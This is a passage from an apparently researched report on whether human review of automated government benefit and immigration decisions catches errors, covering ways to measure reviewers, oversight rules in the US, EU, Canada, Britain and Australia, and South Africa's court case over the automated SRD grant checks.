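Green (2022) argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm because people mostly can't do the job these rules give them. The rules create a false sense of security, he says, so agencies adopt tools they might otherwise have rejected. When something goes wrong, vendors and agencies can also blame the official who approved the output. In an article quoted by the Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021), he and a co-author object to policymakers treating human involvement as "an antidote to algorithmic harms".

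The experiments support the first step of this argument better than the rest. They show that people miss many errors, but not that an agency bought a flawed tool because it had promised to have someone check the output. That would be hard to prove, since officials rarely record what they would have done otherwise. Ministers and departments often respond to questions about error rates by pointing to the person who decides, without saying how many errors that person catches. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, shares part of Green's concern. It warns that merely including a human is unlikely to prevent wrongful outcomes, and that agencies should not use one to deflect accountability (EDPS, 2025).

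The main reply to Green is that the failures of badly designed review are no reason to give up on well-designed review. Some evidence supports this. SSA analysts who chose to use Insight had fewer cases sent back, and DWP hides its fraud scores so that caseworkers judge each request for themselves. The nonprofit caseworkers also did far better with a good chatbot than alone, which matters if the alternative is a caseworker alone rather than a chatbot alone.

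Experiments may also underestimate officials when they prevent them from seeking new information. The Joint Research Centre gave its professionals and its models the same facts about each applicant, and the Los Angeles caseworkers saw only a short question. In a real case, an official can ring Colm, ask when his letter came and call the office that sent it. In the interviews, professionals said they added value in this way, by judging a person's particular situation. But an official can do this only if she has the time and authority to make the call, and many reviewers don't.

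Green doesn't propose removing people either. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public and its representatives would then review the justification, and the agency would need their approval to adopt the tool. The demand for evidence is hard to dispute, because a department that relies on reviewers ought to know whether they catch errors. Requiring approval would slow down harmless tools as well as dangerous ones, and its value depends on honest information. Australia's Cabinet, for example, approved Robodebt based on a proposal that left out the income averaging.

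### What an agency would have to measure

How often officials overrule the machine is the easiest figure to collect, but it is a poor measure of whether they catch its errors. The reviewers in the opening example overturned 85 of 1,000 decisions and added more errors than they removed. An agency could still present this 8.5% as proof that its staff think for themselves. A rate near zero is just as ambiguous, because it could mean that the machine is excellent or that nobody is checking.

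An agency needs a set of cases for which experts have already established the right answer. It should use them to measure the error rates of the machine alone, officials alone, and officials using the machine. The error rate for officials working alone may be high, since Magesh and colleagues cite estimates that 20–40% of decisions in the US Department of Labor's workers' compensation system are wrong.

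The agency also has to measure *c* and *w* separately. It could slip closed cases with known errors into officials' ordinary work and count how many they correct, making sure that no result reaches a claimant. With a hundred planted errors, it could estimate the share officials catch to within about ten percentage points. Measuring how often they spoil correct results takes more cases, roughly 450 to be within two points of a true rate of 5%. The planted errors should be rare, as errors are in real work, because people who find a mistake in every third file will start looking harder.

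The agency should break down the averages by type of error and type of claimant. Officials might catch nearly every arithmetic mistake but rarely notice missing evidence. They might also correct wrong refusals only for people they find sympathetic. To detect selective adherence, the agency could give two groups of officials the same file, changing only the claimant's name and nationality, and compare how often each group accepts the machine's result.

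These tests have to continue after the launch. A new version of the software changes *e*, which changes the value of having someone review every case, and officials' skills may decline. The agency could have staff decide a small random share of cases without the machine, which would help them stay in practice and show whether they are getting worse.

If the results are poor, the agency can have officials review only the claims most likely to contain errors. Suppose that 60 of the 100 errors in the opening example are in 200 claims that the agency can identify in advance, such as those with conflicting evidence. If the same reviewers check only these, they will correct 24 errors and add seven. That leaves 83 errors, compared with 105 if they review every claim. It also takes a fifth of the work, which gives officials time to telephone some of the claimants.

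## What the law requires before a government automates decisions

Agencies can measure how well their software and reviewers perform together, but few laws require it. Most rules instead require a written assessment, and they differ in who checks it. That difference matters because officials who want a tool may launch it despite alarming test results, as happened with Robodebt.

| Rules | What the agency needs before use | Who checks | Do they cover rule-based programs? |
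|---|---|---|---|
| US federal memorandum | Tests and an impact assessment for "high-impact" AI | A colleague who did not help develop the tool | No |
| EU data protection law | An impact assessment if the risk is high, and legal authority for a decision made by machine alone | The agency, and the regulator if a high risk remains | Yes |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Tests and documents from the developer, and the agency's own rights assessment | Mostly the developer and the agency | Mostly no |
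| Canada's directive | A published impact assessment, bias tests and, above the lowest risk level, peer review | Experts, who may come from outside | Yes |
| British data protection law | An impact assessment if the risk is high | The agency, and the regulator if a high risk remains | Yes |

The last column matters because neither Robodebt nor Michigan's MiDAS learned from data, and a law written for AI may not cover such programs at all.

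### The American memorandum

The main American rules are in the Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum that the White House budget office issued on 3 April. It requires agencies to adopt AI faster and to control its riskiest uses. The strictest duties apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with serious effects. AI is presumed to be high-impact when it plays that role in deciding benefit claims, detecting benefit fraud, setting penalties or assessing asylum seekers. An official who disagrees must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

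Before using such a tool, the agency must test it under realistic conditions. An agency that bought the model and can't see inside it can still send it cases and examine the answers. The agency must also write an impact assessment covering the expected benefit compared with the existing process, the quality of the data, the possible harm and the cost. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. After launch, the agency must monitor the tool, train and oversee the people who use it, and offer a timely human review and an appeal where appropriate.

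These duties could prevent many premature deployments, but the memorandum sets no minimum level of performance. An agency could find that its tool gets 20% of claims wrong, record the figure, and sign. The agency must have a plan to stop using a tool that doesn't perform "at an appropriate level", but in practice it decides what level is appropriate. It also doesn't have to publish the assessment, so a claimant's lawyer may never see the error rate.

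The chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. Small, short pilots are exempt if the officer certifies them. This exemption makes sense for a trial on closed files, but a pilot can also decide real claims. The memorandum also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it would not apply to a federal system that worked like Robodebt.

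### What agencies did by the deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they followed these practices or stop using the tool. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports mixed results from inquiries to 28 agencies. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued everything that fell short. The VA completed the compliance entries for 90 high-impact uses and retired four others or moved them back to development. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services had not posted updated inventories.

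An agency's claim of compliance doesn't always match its inventory. A NASA spokesperson said the agency's one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but NASA reported in its inventory that nobody had completed the independent review. Even a full entry shows only that the agency gave an answer, and an outsider usually can't judge the test behind it.

Some agencies instead changed how they classified their tools. The Department of Energy reclassified two Copilot tools at a national laboratory as not high-impact, which removed the duties. This may well have been right, since an office assistant isn't usually used to decide anybody's rights. But an agency that can decide the rules don't apply doesn't need a waiver, which explains why waivers have hardly mattered so far. FedScoop found only one in use, for a document search tool that wasn't high-impact anyway.

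The VA's hospitals show how much depends on whether a tool is classed as high-impact. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) examined two general chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which the department let staff use with patient information. Of the 135 prompts staff had shared on an internal app, 79 were clinical, mostly for drafting notes. The department was also piloting Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to appointments and drafts notes. It classed the scribe as high-impact and applied the safeguards. It did neither for the chat tools, although staff were using them for much the same work.

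VA leaders told the inspectors that the chat tools were like search engines. The inspectors disagreed because chat tools, unlike search engines, write new text that may end up in a patient's record. Leaders had put quick access ahead of safeguards they considered impractical. One said the guidance was to "minimize unnecessary levels of bureaucratic oversight", which is close to the memorandum's wording. Officials could therefore cite the memorandum to justify having fewer of the safeguards it required.

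The inspectors didn't identify any patient who had been harmed. They searched a system that receives about 180,000 safety reports a year and found no mention of AI. This is weak evidence of safety, because the reporting form had no category for AI and the VA couldn't tell which notes a chat tool had written. The inspectors cite a study of AI-drafted clinical notes that found a hallucination rate of 1.5% and an omission rate of 3.5%, with some errors serious enough to affect treatment. Treatment notes are also evidence in disability claims, so a symptom missing from a note could later cost a veteran money.

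The VA accepted the recommendations, one of them only in principle, and aims to carry them out by April 2027. That is a year after the deadline it would have faced if it had classed the chat tools as high-impact.

### Europe's limits on decisions by machine alone

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly serious way. The right has exceptions for contracts and explicit consent, but public bodies mostly need a national or EU law that authorises the decision and protects the people affected. An agency must also assess the risks in advance if the processing is likely to endanger people's rights, and consult the data protection regulator if its precautions leave a high risk.

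Countries can set different limits on automated decisions. Germany's general law on administrative procedure allows a fully automated decision only if another law permits it and officials have no discretion or room for judgement. Under that rule, a law could allow an automated check of Colm's contribution record, but an official would have to decide whether he had good cause to miss his examination. Germany's rule for social benefits is looser. It allows a fully automated decision unless something about the case calls for an official, so a person or a system has to identify those cases.

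The word "solely" leaves a loophole, because a government agency could have an official approve whatever the machine proposes. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed it in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave them a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant might have had no way to get an explanation, because the lender couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA wouldn't have had to.

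The ruling concerned credit, but its reasoning could apply to public bodies too. A benefits office that refuses nearly everyone with a high risk score is probably drawing strongly on it, even if a person signs each letter. The answer is less clear when a score only selects people for investigation, as in Amsterdam, because a court would first have to decide whether being investigated affects a person seriously enough for the rule to apply. The Court also didn't say how much reliance is too much. To prove that its officials really decide, an agency would need to know how often they depart from the score and why, and few agencies publish that information.

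The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" uses. These include public authorities using AI to assess who is eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, cancel or reclaim them. They also include using AI to help officials examine asylum, visa and residence applications, using it to help judges research and apply the law, and many police uses.

A tool on the list is exempt from these duties if it poses no significant risk, for example because it does a narrow procedural task or only prepares for a person's assessment. The exemption doesn't cover tools that profile people, so a tool that gives individual claimants a fraud score doesn't qualify. Asylum summaries are harder to classify. An agency could call a summary preparatory, but one that left out Dawit's explanation about the Ethiopian calendar could determine the outcome of his case.

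The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its training data, document how it works, and design it so that people can oversee it. For the public uses described here, the developer generally certifies its own compliance. A public agency must then assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before first using the system, and send the results to a regulator, which doesn't have to approve them. An agency that builds its own tool does both jobs, so the system could go live without any outsider having tested it.

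These duties were due to start in August 2026. An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on this list, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. Public authorities may have even longer for older systems, because the Act as passed in 2024 gave them until August 2030 to make those systems comply. Until the duties apply, people facing an automated benefit decision in the EU must rely mainly on data protection law and their own country's administrative law.

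### Canada, Britain and Australia

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, comes closest to requiring an outside check. It covers federal systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them, including rule-based programs. Before launch, a department must complete a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels, publish the result, and test the system for bias. Above the lowest level, qualified experts must review the system, and the department must publish at least a summary of their findings. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision.

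The experts can come from a university or another part of government, so they may have less reason to approve a bad tool than a colleague would. But each department fills in its own questionnaire, and the directive is an internal policy enforced mainly by the Treasury Board rather than the courts. The directive did not stop the immigration department from refusing an applicant because of job duties that an AI tool had made up, possibly because the department classes document-writing tools as low risk. The Treasury Board revised the directive in June 2025 and gave older systems a year to meet the new requirements.

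After leaving the EU, Britain kept the general bar on decisions made solely by machine, but it loosened that rule in February 2026, when changes under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect. The Act permits most such decisions if the organisation tells people about them, lets them comment on and contest the result, and provides human intervention. These safeguards mostly apply after the decision, so they depend on a claimant noticing the mistake and having the energy to object.

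The stricter rule still applies to decisions that use sensitive data, including health data. People get less protection when the decision is about their earnings. Colm's benefit depends on the state of his back, so the Department for Communities couldn't simply let software refuse him on medical grounds.

Before launching an automated system, UK public bodies must assess high-risk data processing and, in England, Scotland and Wales, consider the effect on equality. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached the equality duty by using live facial recognition without taking reasonable steps to find out whether it was biased by race or sex. A department that never tested a benefits score for bias could face the same argument. DWP could reply that it had at least tried to collect the data it needed to test its fraud model.

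Australia has been slow to turn the lessons of Robodebt into law. In November 2023 the government accepted the Royal Commission's recommendations, some only in principle. One was for a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. The government consulted on this framework from late 2024 to January 2025, but doesn't seem to have passed a general statute yet. From 10 December 2026, a narrower change to privacy law will require agencies to describe in their privacy policies how they use computer programs in decisions that significantly affect people. The change covers rule-based programs, so an agency would have to disclose a scheme like Robodebt, but wouldn't have to show that the debts were correct.

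### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

If the law requires little before launch, people have to challenge automated decisions in court afterwards, and the court may decide the case without addressing the automation. The judge who restored the American humanities grants did not rule on whether an agency may rely on unchecked ChatGPT answers. In South Africa, however, a court has examined the automated checks themselves.

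The Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 (about $23) a month to adults aged 18 to 59 who have almost no income. In a judgment for the High Court in Pretoria, Twala (2025) describes how the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) vets applicants, who apply through an online form. SASSA compares their details with government databases on tax, unemployment insurance, student aid and civil records, and asks banks whether an applicant received more than R624 that month. If the bank's answer conflicts with the databases, SASSA relies on the bank's answer. A refused applicant can appeal online within 90 days but cannot submit new evidence.

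Suppose Thandi has no job. Her brother sends her R400 to buy their mother's medicine, and a neighbour lends her R300. The bank reports R700, so SASSA refuses her application, although she has no income. On appeal, she can't submit her brother's message explaining what the R400 was for.

SASSA's mistake was to treat every deposit as income, much as Robodebt treated an annual average as fortnightly pay. Comparing deposits with R624 takes only a fixed rule, not machine learning, although Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), an explainer by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, treats the case as a warning about AI.

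Two campaign groups, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, began the case in 2023. They cited a 2021 research report which suggested that outdated unemployment records led SASSA to wrongly reject 35% of eligible people, or about 4.5 million out of 13 million. The estimate was based on the age of the data and how often people change jobs, so it is much less certain than a count of wrongful rejections, which nobody seems to have published.

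The judgment also includes a fall in approvals from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April, when new rules made applications online-only and cut the income limit from R595 to R350. Wits University attributes the fall in recipients to the digital application process. But applications also fell, from 15.8 million to 8.1 million, so the approval rate stayed at 69%. The drop came from fewer people applying, perhaps because they could not get online or no longer qualified, so it doesn't show that the automated checks had become harsher.

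The government argued that a grant on this scale needs protection against fraud and error, and that no other method proves income as reliably as a bank check. Twala agreed that safeguards are necessary and found nothing wrong with asking applicants where they get money. But he held that "income" means regular money from work or investments and "financial support" means support a person is entitled to, so a loan from a neighbour is neither. The bank check counts deposits regardless of their purpose, and some applicants share an account with relatives or have none.

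Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable, but the government had expected applicants to keep its records up to date, which Twala called absurd. He concluded that both checks were unreasonable and breached the constitution, and that officials used them partly to reduce the number of recipients. The government estimated that 18.3 million people qualified but had budgeted for only 10.5 million. If officials wanted fewer recipients, better software would not have solved the problem, because false refusals helped them stay within the budget.

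Accounts differ on how the court treated the bank check. Fasken's *Breaking barriers high court declares SRD grant rules unconstitutional* (2025) lists the database checks, online-only applications and the ban on new evidence among the rules the court struck down, but not the bank check. Daily Maverick (2026) reports that the court ordered the government to improve bank verification, while Wits University says the court declared the check invalid too. None of these accounts describes a ban on automation, and Gaffley writes that automated decisions are not inherently unlawful.

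The order has had little practical effect so far because the government's appeal suspended it. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, judges questioned whether people too poor to buy a phone should have to apply online (Damons, 2026, *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*). SASSA replied that it offers free call centres and kiosks where staff help people apply (SABC News, 2026, *SASSA tells court measures are in place to improve SRD grant access*). These services help people who can't use the form, but not someone like Thandi, who completed it correctly. The Treasury warned that expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year.

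The Supreme Court of Appeal reserved judgment. The Department of Social Development has since told Parliament that it can't finalise its plan for permanent income support until the court rules, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*. About eight million people receive the grant, which the government has extended to March 2028. Even if the campaigners win, someone the 2022 rules wrongly excluded will have waited more than four years for a final answer.

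### Whether these duties delay useful tools

The usual objection to duties like these is that they keep good tools from people who need them. Suppose an office decides 1,000 valid claims a month, and a new program would pay people four weeks sooner. A three-month test would make claimants wait up to 12,000 extra weeks in total. That delay harms them, and an agency that tests for three months when two weeks would be enough is harming them needlessly.

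But the program will refuse some of these people by mistake. If each person wrongly refused takes 30 weeks to win an appeal, the program saves time overall only if it wrongly refuses fewer than about 12% of these people. Each month, it would save 2,300 weeks of waiting at an error rate of 5%, but add 2,800 at 20%. An agency that hasn't tested the program doesn't know whether it will reduce or increase the total wait. The calculation also understates the harm of wrongful refusals, because some people never appeal.

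The American evidence supports the objection less than one might expect. Many tools were already in use when the 2025 memorandum appeared, and agencies could keep using them during the year they had to document their safeguards. A policy analyst told FedScoop that agencies had been working on similar requirements since March 2024. Staff in the VA's hospitals got chat tools before the safeguards existed, and the department agreed to develop them only after inspectors raised concerns.

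Some supporters of automation also want these tools tested. In *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes*, written for the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, Sill (2026) argues that AI can speed up well-defined work and free staff for complex cases, but that it can cause errors and unfair outcomes if agencies use it in benefit decisions without adequate testing and oversight.

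The objection applies more strongly to paperwork that produces no information. Agencies can spend months on a questionnaire without learning how often a tool is wrong. A shorter rule could require them to run the tool on closed cases and publish staff error rates with and without it. For a system already in use, agencies could start by checking its refusals. If SASSA checked 400 randomly chosen refusals by hand and asked each applicant what the deposits were for, it could estimate the share of wrong refusals to within about five percentage points.
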